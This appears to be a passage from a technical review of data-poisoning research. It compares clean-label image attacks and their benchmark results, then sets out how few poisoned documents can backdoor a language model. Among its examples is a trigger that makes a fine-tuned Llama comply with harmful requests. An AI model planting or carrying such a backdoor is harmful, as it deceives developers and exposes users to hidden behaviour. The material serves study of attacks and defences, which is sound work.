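Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, did away with the simulated training steps. They started from label flipping, which works because training on the mislabelled target follows the gradient

g_t = ∇θ L(F(x_t, θ), y_adv),

where F(x, θ) is the model's output for image x. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled fish, but can alter P correctly labelled dogs so that their average gradient points in nearly the same direction. If Δᵢ is the change to image xᵢ, that average is

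g_p = (1/P) Σᵢ ∇θ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

When the victim takes a small step of size α on the poisons, the adversarial loss changes by about

−α g_t·g_p = −α‖g_t‖‖g_p‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss falls whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees, so the attacker minimises

B = 1 − g_t·g_p / (‖g_t‖‖g_p‖) = 1 − cos φ.

Suppose a model has two weights. The mislabelled target would give the gradient (3, 4), and the poisons give (4, 3). The cosine similarity of these gradients is 24/25, so B = 0.04. A step of size 0.01 on the poisons lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.24. The same step on the mislabelled target would lower it by about 0.25.

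The formula is closely related to both earlier attacks. If MetaPoison simulated only one small training step and ignored the clean data, its objective would also be to increase g_t·g_p. If the victim trains only a final layer, the gradient for an image labelled "dog" is the image's feature vector multiplied by a number that depends on the model's confidence. Matching the gradients of one poison and the target then means making their features point in the same direction, which is nearly feature collision. Gradient matching extends this to the weights of every layer.

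The attacker aligns the gradients only at the weights of an already trained model, while the victim's weights keep changing. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, the adversarial loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. The loss may not be low at that point, and they acknowledge that continued alignment is a strong assumption. When they measured alignment on a ResNet-18, the average stayed positive throughout poisoned training but was positive only at first in clean training.

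Matching only the gradients' directions works better than matching their lengths too, at least on large networks. Adding length to the objective lowered success on ResNet-18 from 91% to 61%, although it helped on very narrow networks. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) reports that matching both improves attacks on deep hashing, which turns images into short codes for search. The better choice may therefore depend on the type of model.

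For each attack, Geiping and colleagues ran 250 rounds of crafting from each of eight random starting points and kept the poisons with the lowest B. With only 50 rounds, success fell from 91% to 40%. Accounting for data augmentation mattered even more. When the victim cropped and flipped images but the attacker ignored this, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time. Applying random crops and flips during crafting raised the rate to 91.25%.

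### How gradient matching performed

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. Each success rate covers ten targets, with eight victim models per target.

| Attack | Six-layer network, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
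| MetaPoison | 35% (bound 16) | 43% |

Feature collision succeeded 53% of the time on the small network, so the 0% reported with MetaPoison doesn't hold for all training from scratch. In these newer tests, the attacker could make larger changes to the pixels and used the crafting routine developed for gradient matching, including its random crops and flips. Feature collision still failed almost every time on the deeper ResNet-18.

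MetaPoison may have been at a disadvantage in this test. Its designers had tuned it for a bound of 8 with a colour shift, and it did worse on the small network at a bound of 32 than at 16. Geiping and Huang co-wrote both papers, so this comparison isn't independent either.

Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With a bound of 8 and a budget of 0.05%, it succeeded on 80% of ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. The test used ten targets with one victim each, so the standard error is about 13 percentage points. All the poisons came from the class whose label the attacker wanted. A typical ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the dataset, so a budget of 0.05% means altering about half the class, and the 0.1% used in other ImageNet tests means altering practically all of it.

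When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed 70% of the training data, clean and poisoned examples alike, three of five attacks still succeeded. They also poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 32, and trained five models on Google Cloud AutoML for one target. All five models ranked the attacker's label among their top five predictions for the target, but only one ranked it first.

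### What has followed since 2025

Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, trying to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes in turn. For each of these 900 attacks, they poisoned 1% of the training set and trained eight models from scratch. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Success depended on both the airplane and the label. Tests with only ten targets, such as those in *Witches' Brew*, can therefore give quite different averages depending on which targets are drawn.

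Engstrom and colleagues returned to the original two-level problem and found a way to compute exact gradients through a whole training run. Their method saves only a few intermediate states and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. For a run of T steps divided into k segments at each level, this takes 1 + log_k T training runs, or four for 1,000 steps with k = 10. But the exact gradients of an ordinary training run were of little use and often infinite. To get useful ones, they had to change the network and its training, for example by moving the batch-normalisation layers. An attacker usually can't choose the victim's network or training setup.

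Their method lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%. They didn't use it to attack a single target, so it is not yet clear whether exact gradients would beat gradient matching in that case. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) also tests poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, using an approximation that needs less computation and is based on the curvature of the training loss. It tests this only on small models, such as a network with two convolutional layers.

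Gradient matching has spread beyond image classifiers. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies it to language-model pretraining to make a model answer a secret prompt with a secret response that the poisons don't spell out. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so the method adjusts continuous numbers that determine which tokens appear. For image backdoors, *Checkerboard* (2026) instead derives a trigger pattern from a formula, so the attacker doesn't need to optimise the poisons. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a defence, still treats feature collision as one of three representative clean-label attacks, alongside Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

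### What each attack costs

Huang and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison (2 steps × 2 for differentiating through them × 60 rounds × 24 surrogates). They compare this with 12,000 for feature collision and conclude that the two methods need similar amounts of compute, excluding surrogate training.

This comparison greatly understates the computation MetaPoison needs, because its look-ahead steps also process the clean images. With 500 poisons, MetaPoison makes 5,760 passes for each of 50,000 images, or 288 million in total. Feature collision processes only the poisons, so 500 poisons at 12,000 passes each take 6 million.

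Geiping and colleagues count the surrogates too and calculate that one MetaPoison attack takes the equivalent of 8,893 training epochs. Their sum for the initial training should be 276 epochs rather than 253, which barely changes the total. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on a graphics processor to craft 500 poisons. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a MetaPoison attack on ImageNet would take more than 500 days, compared with less than four hours for gradient matching.

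Gradient matching takes less compute because it needs only one trained model, which the attacker can often download, and processes only the poisons during crafting. Running 250 rounds from each of eight starts takes 2,000 rounds per poison. Doubling this for the extra differentiation, as Huang and colleagues do, gives about 4,000 passes per poison, or 2 million for 500 poisons.

Both newer attacks also avoid feature collision's β, stopping distance and watermark. Most of their own settings either control the amount of computation, where more usually helps, or limit the visible changes.

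| | Feature collision | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The victim's feature extractor and its weights; no training data | Training data similar to the victim's and a suitable surrogate architecture; the starting weights too in the fine-tuning test | A trained model with the same or a similar architecture, and the images to alter |
| Settings to tune | β, rounds, step size, stopping distance; also opacity, bases and number of poisons for end-to-end victims | Look-ahead steps, surrogates, rounds, step sizes, pixel and colour bounds, number of poisons | Rounds, restarts, step size, pixel bound, augmentation, number of poisons |
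| Forward and backward passes per poison, surrogate training excluded | 12,000 | 5,760, plus the same number for every clean image | About 4,000 |
| Surrogate training | None if the victim's weights are public | 24 networks, trained throughout crafting | One network, or none if a public one is suitable |
| Frozen extractor | 100% of 1,099 targets with one poison each | 100% of 10 targets with one poison each | No result in *Witches' Brew* |
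| End-to-end fine-tuning | About 60% with 50 poisons and a watermark | 100% with about 25 poisons | No result in *Witches' Brew* |
| Training from scratch, CIFAR-10, 1% budget | 0% in the MetaPoison tests; 1% and 53% in *Witches' Brew* | 40–90% in its own tests; 35% and 43% in *Witches' Brew* | 86% and 90% |

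## Do the reported success rates hold in a common test?

The success rates so far are hard to compare because each paper chose its own network, training settings and targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained networks and mostly with one or two pairs of classes. They reran both attacks, along with two backdoor attacks, under a common procedure.

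Each trial used one of ten separately trained copies of the network and a randomly chosen target image, base class and set of base images. Each success rate is an average over 100 trials unless stated otherwise, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

### Two backdoor attacks with correct labels

Both backdoor attacks use a small patch as the trigger, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. For example, an attacker might want any fish picture with the patch to be classified as a dog.

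In the clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker first makes pictures of dogs hard for a network to recognise as dogs:

x̂ = b + argmax L(b + δ, y; θ), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

Here b is the dog picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the pixels and ε is the limit on the size of that change. The attacker then adds the patch to each altered picture. A network trained on these pictures can't rely on the usual signs of a dog, so training favors using the patch instead.

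The hidden-trigger backdoor attack keeps the patch out of the training data. The attacker adds it to a picture of a fish, t̃, and uses feature collision to craft a dog picture with nearly the same features:

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t̃)‖², with no pixel of x more than ε from b.

When the victim's model learns to classify the poisoned images as dogs, it should also learn to classify fish with the patch as dogs. The attacker does not show the patch until test time, so the defender cannot find it by inspecting the training set.

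### Repeating the original experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues began by recreating one of the original experiments for each attack, apart from the random sampling.

| Attack | Poisons | Victim | Limit on pixel changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 of 50,000 images | Small AlexNet, all layers fine-tuned | Penalty only, no bound | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 of 500 | ResNet-18, frozen extractor | 25.5 | 88% |
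| Clean-label backdoor | 500 of 50,000 | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 16 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 of 50,000 | Modified AlexNet, frozen extractor | 16 | 69% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because almost everything else differs between the rows. Convex Polytope's 88% also comes from a test in which the attacker has the victim's own network, which is easier than the grey-box and black-box settings Zhu and colleagues designed the attack for.

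Feature collision's 92% success rate is much higher than the roughly 60% Shafahi and colleagues reported for 50 poisons. Part of the difference comes from the choice of classes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used only airplane targets and frog bases, the success rate fell to 80%. Shafahi and colleagues measured 53% for random airplanes, so a gap of 27 points remains.

The victim's training settings may account for a little of this gap. Both teams fine-tuned with Adam in batches of 128. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.0000156 (they print the result with one zero too few). The original used 0.0000185 for 10 epochs, so a weight could move about 1.7 times as far in total in Schwarzschild and colleagues' training. But the loss in the original training had already levelled off, so that training hadn't simply ended too early.

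The poisons may also have been more heavily altered. One replicated poison started as a picture of a cat and ended up unrecognisable. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, but feature collision did far worse when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the pixel changes.

### Changing one condition at a time

They then changed parts of each experiment to see how much the success rate depended on them.

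| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated experiment | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (unchanged) | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
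| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (unchanged) | 2% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

**Augmentation and optimiser.** Developers routinely combine normalisation, which rescales the colour values, with random crops and flips to improve accuracy. For Convex Polytope with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser for image networks), the success rate is 19% in the main text and 12% in the appendix, both large drops from 88%.

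Augmentation probably hurts the attacks on pretrained networks by producing features that separate the classes better. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures rose from 87% to 95% with augmentation, so fewer targets would have been close to a boundary. Augmentation can also stop a small network from memorising its training data. The AlexNet trained with Adam classified 99.99% of its training pictures correctly without augmentation but only 90% with it. A network that misclassifies some clean training pictures may also misclassify some poisons, and those poisons no longer force the target into their class.

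The clean-label backdoor has an additional problem because the victim model trains from scratch on the patched images. A flip moves the patch from the lower right corner to the lower left, and a crop can remove part or all of it, so the trigger appears in its usual place less often during training.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. When both networks used augmentation, their results support this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. Feature collision's success rate rose from 42% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither attack was tested with SGD without augmentation, so it is unclear how much the optimiser matters in that case.

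Feature collision almost always failed on ResNet-18. This fits the earlier suspicion that a small AlexNet helps the attacker because it can't learn to separate the target from 50 varied poisons. The hidden-trigger attack also did much worse on ResNet-18, possibly because ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole picture before the final layer, which weakens the effect of a patch in one corner. The clean-label backdoor lost only 6 points, perhaps because almost any network trained from scratch can learn to recognise a fixed patch.

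A perturbation bound of 8 reduced feature collision's success rate by 85 points. The original attack relied on a watermark at 30% opacity, but staying within the bound for any pair of pictures would limit the opacity to about 3%. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. It doesn't need a watermark, and Zhu and colleagues note that its objective is less demanding for the same amount of perturbation.

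The clean-label backdoor probably failed because smaller changes left the dogs easy to recognise, so the network relied less on the patch. The bound also applies to the patched picture, which limits how visible the trigger can be during training. The size of the drop for the hidden-trigger attack is uncertain because Schwarzschild and colleagues give the attack's original bound as 16 in one place and 8 in another.

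To avoid the original experiments' overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning data, Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes differ from CIFAR-10's, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 16%, but the 92% was measured on AlexNet. On a ResNet-18 with overlapping data, the rate was 4%. The hidden-trigger attack also had a higher success rate on ResNet-18 without the overlap, at 25% compared with 18%.

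Overlapping data was therefore probably not the main reason for the high original rates. New data may even help the attacker, because an extractor trained on other classes separates the new ones less clearly. The final benchmark used the same combination of datasets, and its fine-tuned ResNet-18 was only 80% accurate on clean pictures. The clean-label backdoor failed because the victim model has to learn to recognise the patch, and a frozen extractor can't learn new features.

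Poisons crafted on one architecture rarely worked on another, except in the clean-label backdoor attack, whose original experiment already used different networks for crafting and training. The triggerless attacks also depended heavily on the exact target picture. Flipping it left to right cut the success rate to 7% for feature collision and 40% for Convex Polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat these rates as upper limits for a physical object such as a car, since a new photograph would differ by more than a flip.

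The success of the backdoor attacks also depended on the size and pattern of the trigger patch. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 20% of trials with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and 69% with one of 8 by 8, which covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 86% of trials with the small patch and 100% with the large one. When the two attacks swapped patch designs, resized to fit, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 2%.

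### When "clean" poisons look wrong

The unrecognisable cat is hardly a clean-label poison, since an honest labeller couldn't tell it was a cat. Convex Polytope, at its original bound of 25.5, also made an image of an airplane very noisy. A reviewer might still label it "airplane", but could easily notice that something was wrong.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) explains that the penalty in feature collision doesn't guarantee clean-looking poisons and recommends a fixed bound on changes instead. The penalty discourages changes without capping their size, so the algorithm can still make a large change if it brings the poison's features close enough to the target's.

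A bound of 8 is common in research on adversarial examples. It makes the attacks comparable, but Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't ask people to label the poisons, so it only approximates what a reviewer would accept.

### The same share of poisons, but more data

One experiment kept the poison budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set to test whether a percentage is a good measure of the budget. Each attack otherwise kept its own experimental setup.

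| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 of 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 of 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The standard errors imply about 50 trials per setting for the first three attacks and 100 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Convex Polytope appears twice as effective as feature collision in a test with 500 images, but only a third as effective in a test with 50,000.

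Convex Polytope probably becomes less effective because clean pictures of the target's class accumulate around the target. Extra poisons don't necessarily offset these pictures, since a few poisons are enough to surround the target and the algorithm can give the rest a weight of zero. Feature collision moves every poison towards the target, so each one adds to the attack's effect. The clean-label backdoor needs a network that has learned enough to classify ordinary dogs easily and altered ones with difficulty, which is unlikely after training from scratch on 500 pictures.

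These rates don't exactly match those from the replicated experiments. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in those experiments with 50 poisons among 50,000 images, but only 78% of the time here with 500. These rates are therefore more useful for showing trends than for estimating how effective a given number of poisons would be.

The trends also depend on the setup. Under the final benchmark's conditions, with a frozen feature extractor for every attack, feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. Convex Polytope's success rate peaked at 33% with 25 poisons among 2,500 images and fell to 4% with 500 among 50,000.

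### The final benchmark

The benchmark trains every victim model with SGD, normalisation and augmentation, and sets the perturbation bound to 8 for all attacks. Backdoor attacks all use a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and bases.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim pretrains a model on CIFAR-100, freezes its feature extractor and trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has one ResNet-18. In the white-box setting, the victim uses that same ResNet-18 as its extractor. The black-box success rate is the average for two victims, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. Victims that train from scratch use 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and their success rate is the average across all three architectures.

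The second dataset is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the transfer test, the victim pretrains on 100 of them and fine-tunes on the other 100. In both the transfer and from-scratch tests, the attacker has a VGG16 and may use 250 poisoned images. The from-scratch test has only 25 trials.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
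|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

An appendix table gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for several attacks, such as 16% for feature collision. On the project's results page, Schwarzschild and colleagues list the same rates as the table above.

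Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack when the attacker has the victim's extractor. None of the attacks works well on an unknown extractor, and the black-box rates slightly overstate the poisons' effect because a clean model would also give some targets the attacker's label. The clean MobileNetV2 and VGG11 misclassified 20% and 25% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, respectively. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the clean models would give between 2% and 3% of random targets the attacker's label.

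Gradient matching is the only attack that succeeds with any regularity when models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its success rate averages 26% across ResNet-18 (45%), MobileNetV2 (25%) and VGG11 (8%). *Witches' Brew* reported 90% for gradient matching on ResNet-18 with the same share of poisons but twice the perturbation bound. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than gradient matching's, but with 25 trials that difference could be due to chance.

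### More poisons and more surrogates

Feature collision had a 49% success rate in the white-box TinyImageNet test but 22% on CIFAR-10. The number of poisons allowed may explain the difference. All the poisons come from one class, and the 250 used on TinyImageNet equal half of that class's images, while the 25 used on CIFAR-10 equal a tenth of the class's fine-tuning images.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also raised the budget on CIFAR-10 while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,500 images. In the last two columns, the attacker crafted poisons on several architectures at once.

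| Poisons | Feature collision, white-box | Convex Polytope, white-box | Feature collision with ensemble, black-box | Convex Polytope with ensemble, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 24% | 19.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 59% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| 250 | 93% | 49% | 69% | 37% |

The benchmark paper says that using more poisoned images almost always raises success rates only slightly, but feature collision's success rate quadrupled when the number of poisoned images rose from 50 to 250. Using 250 means altering every fine-tuning image in the base class, which few attackers could do.

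In the table, Convex Polytope and feature collision are about equal with 50 poisons, and feature collision is well ahead with 250, so the choice between them depends on how many pictures the attacker can place. The backdoor attacks never exceeded 10% success at any of these budgets. Aghakhani and colleagues recount that Convex Polytope outperformed an ensemble version of feature collision in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, especially in black-box tests. Those experiments, however, used few poisons and a larger perturbation bound.

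Google Images results give some idea of how many images an attacker could poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the sources of the first 100 results for each CIFAR-10 class. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images, so an attacker who controlled it could poison roughly a tenth of the class. The CIFAR-10 benchmark allows about the same share, which they consider a large budget for realistic settings. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, a tenth of one class is only 0.01% of the data.

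### What the benchmark leaves out

The final benchmark does not test end-to-end fine-tuning, although many developers adapt models this way. It also omits MetaPoison and tests gradient matching only for training from scratch. The only figures for feature collision under end-to-end fine-tuning come from the replicated experiment and its variations, which start from an AlexNet that few developers would use today.

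The common test replaces clean pictures with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned ones to the dataset. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes attacks easier because it also reduces the amount of clean data. An attacker who posts pictures online can add to a dataset but usually can't remove anything from it.

In the benchmark, all the poisons are in the data that the victim uses for the final task, and the pretraining data is always clean. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes another type of attack, in which the attacker poisons the pretraining data and the effect persists after the victim fine-tunes on clean data.

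### Later tests on easy and hard targets

Success rates averaged over random targets can also hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues ran the benchmark's attacks on CIFAR-10 and divided the targets into easy and hard ones by how often clean models classified them correctly during training. With a frozen ResNet-18 extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the easy targets and 49.8% of the hard ones. The researchers left out Convex Polytope because one attack took more than an hour on a GPU, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 for feature collision.

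The difference can be larger when a model is trained from scratch. When Xu and colleagues tried to make a VGG-13 model label targets as birds, gradient matching succeeded in 22% of trials on hard targets and 100% on easy ones. But on TinyImageNet, their measure of difficulty often ranked targets in the wrong order. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of trials on targets rated hard and 25% on targets rated easy. They attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

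Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets because security is about the worst case. That makes sense when an attacker needs one particular picture misclassified. But if any of a thousand pictures would do, the worst case for the defender is the easiest target, and the average success rate across targets understates the danger.

They also propose a measure that requires only a trained model's weights, which could make it practical for large pretrained models. For a target x and the label y that the attacker wants, it is the smallest training step that produces this label:

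δ = min{η > 0 : F(x, θ − ηg) = y}, where g = ∇θ L(F(x, θ), y).

F(x, θ) is the model's predicted label in the condition and the model's output in the loss. A small δ means the model is already close to giving the target the attacker's label. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the labels that gradient matching produced most and least often. In eight classes, the more frequent label had the smaller average δ.

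These tests use small image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues leave foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, to future work. Their closest experiment uses latent diffusion models, which generate images. The attacker disguises a copyrighted picture as another picture, the base image. Someone then uses the disguised picture in textual inversion, which teaches the generator a new "word" without changing its weights. This resembles adapter fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small add-on to a frozen model. The generator learned the style of one copyrighted picture but not that of another with a simpler layout. The attack with the first picture also failed when the researchers heavily blurred the base image. They report individual examples but no success rate, so the experiment suggests only that the choice of target matters for these models too.

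## How many poisoned examples does it take to backdoor a language model?

Clean-label image attacks need careful optimisation, but a language model gives the attacker an easier job. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it, so the attacker writes both the input and the answer. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes documents in which the trigger comes first and the desired behaviour follows. Training lowers the loss

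L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is token number t, and this makes the behaviour more probable after the trigger. The attacker needs no surrogate model, and nothing has to collide in feature space. (*Winter Soldier*, which does optimise its poisons, is an exception.)

Unlike a feature collision, a backdoor requires the attacker to get the trigger into a later prompt, either by typing it or by leaving it somewhere the model will read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a website containing a trigger that makes a backdoored model output gibberish, so the model becomes useless whenever it retrieves text from that site.

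### 250 documents among billions of tokens

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so the attacker would need many more poisoned documents to keep the same share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

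The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential earlier study had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three runs for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models in total.

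The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned example began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. A backdoor that produces vulnerable code, for example, can be tested reliably only after further training.

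To measure success, they had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text had noticeably degraded. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations were gibberish, so it is not an attack success rate.

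With 250 or 500 poisoned examples, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed on all of them. The minimum is somewhere between 100 and 250, and it may be close to 100 for the larger models. Anthropic's charts show that the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned examples began producing gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 of them.

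The charts also show that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant across model sizes. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack progressed almost identically in all four sizes. With 250, the smallest model, at 600 million parameters, was if anything the hardest to poison. It learned the backdoor last, after about 75% of its training, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

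The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives their share:

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 6 billion (half the usual amount) | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% |
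| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share in the first row is 43 times the share in the last. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest training set would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

However, model size and the amount of training data increase together in these experiments. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by extra clean text. The number of poisoned examples needed might therefore stay nearly constant because these two effects cancel. The runs with half and double the data are a better test of dilution alone because they keep the model the same. They cover only a fourfold range, from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, so a small model trained on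 far more text could need more poisoned examples.

### Spreading the poisons out

To test dilution more directly, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. The backdoor in this experiment made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched. The researchers also tested prompts with no trigger and prompts with a phrase resembling it, both of which the model should continue in English.

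In one experiment, poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data over 300 training steps. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. In another experiment, every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch contained poisoned examples. How often the poisoned batches appeared also made little difference.

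For the backdoor to work, the model had to see more poisoned examples when they made up 50% of a poisoned batch than when they made up 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and putting more poisoned examples in each batch spreads them over fewer steps. One possible reason is that common optimisers limit how far a weight moves in a single step, however many examples push it in the same direction.

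An attack can need many more poisons when they are concentrated in a few batches. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisons. All three reached a high success rate after four batches, so the amount of clean text they had already seen made no clear difference. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences, so four batches contain 4,096 poisons, more than sixteen times the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The two experiments also trained different behaviours, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 250 figure applies to poisons scattered thinly through the data, which is what an attacker who posts on the web should expect.

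### Why clean text gets in the way so little

The likely explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Suppose a model stores the link between trigger and behaviour in a single weight w, which starts at zero, and that the probability of the behaviour after the trigger is

q = 1/(1 + e^(6 − w)).

The probability q starts at about 0.25%. If each poison raises w by 0.1 × (1 − q), q reaches about 7% after 35 poisons, 50% after 70 and 86% after 140. Clean documents don't contain the trigger and don't change w, so the result is the same with a thousand of them or a billion. Halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the number of poisons needed.

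In a real network, the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen behavior is spread over many weights that training on clean text also changes. Clean training can therefore weaken the backdoor, though it doesn't directly counteract it. In a triggerless image attack, clean pictures of the target's class do counteract the poisons directly.

The proof that one poisoned example can backdoor a linear classifier requires that example's vector to be longer when there are more clean examples. An attacker who writes text can't lengthen a token's vector this way, so the proof offers less support than it seems to for the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size.

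### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and answers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in 2023 that this data could be poisoned too. According to Souly and colleagues, the attack needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a T5 model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. Later work often reported only the share of poisoned examples and didn't examine how success changed with the amount of clean data.

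Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to keep refusing harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Each fine-tuning set contained harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests with no trigger and a refusal. The refusals teach the model to comply only after the trigger, which keeps the backdoor hidden. They trained the model on the data once, in batches of 32, and repeated each setting five times.

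The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisons, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. With n examples in the dataset and k poisons, it is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

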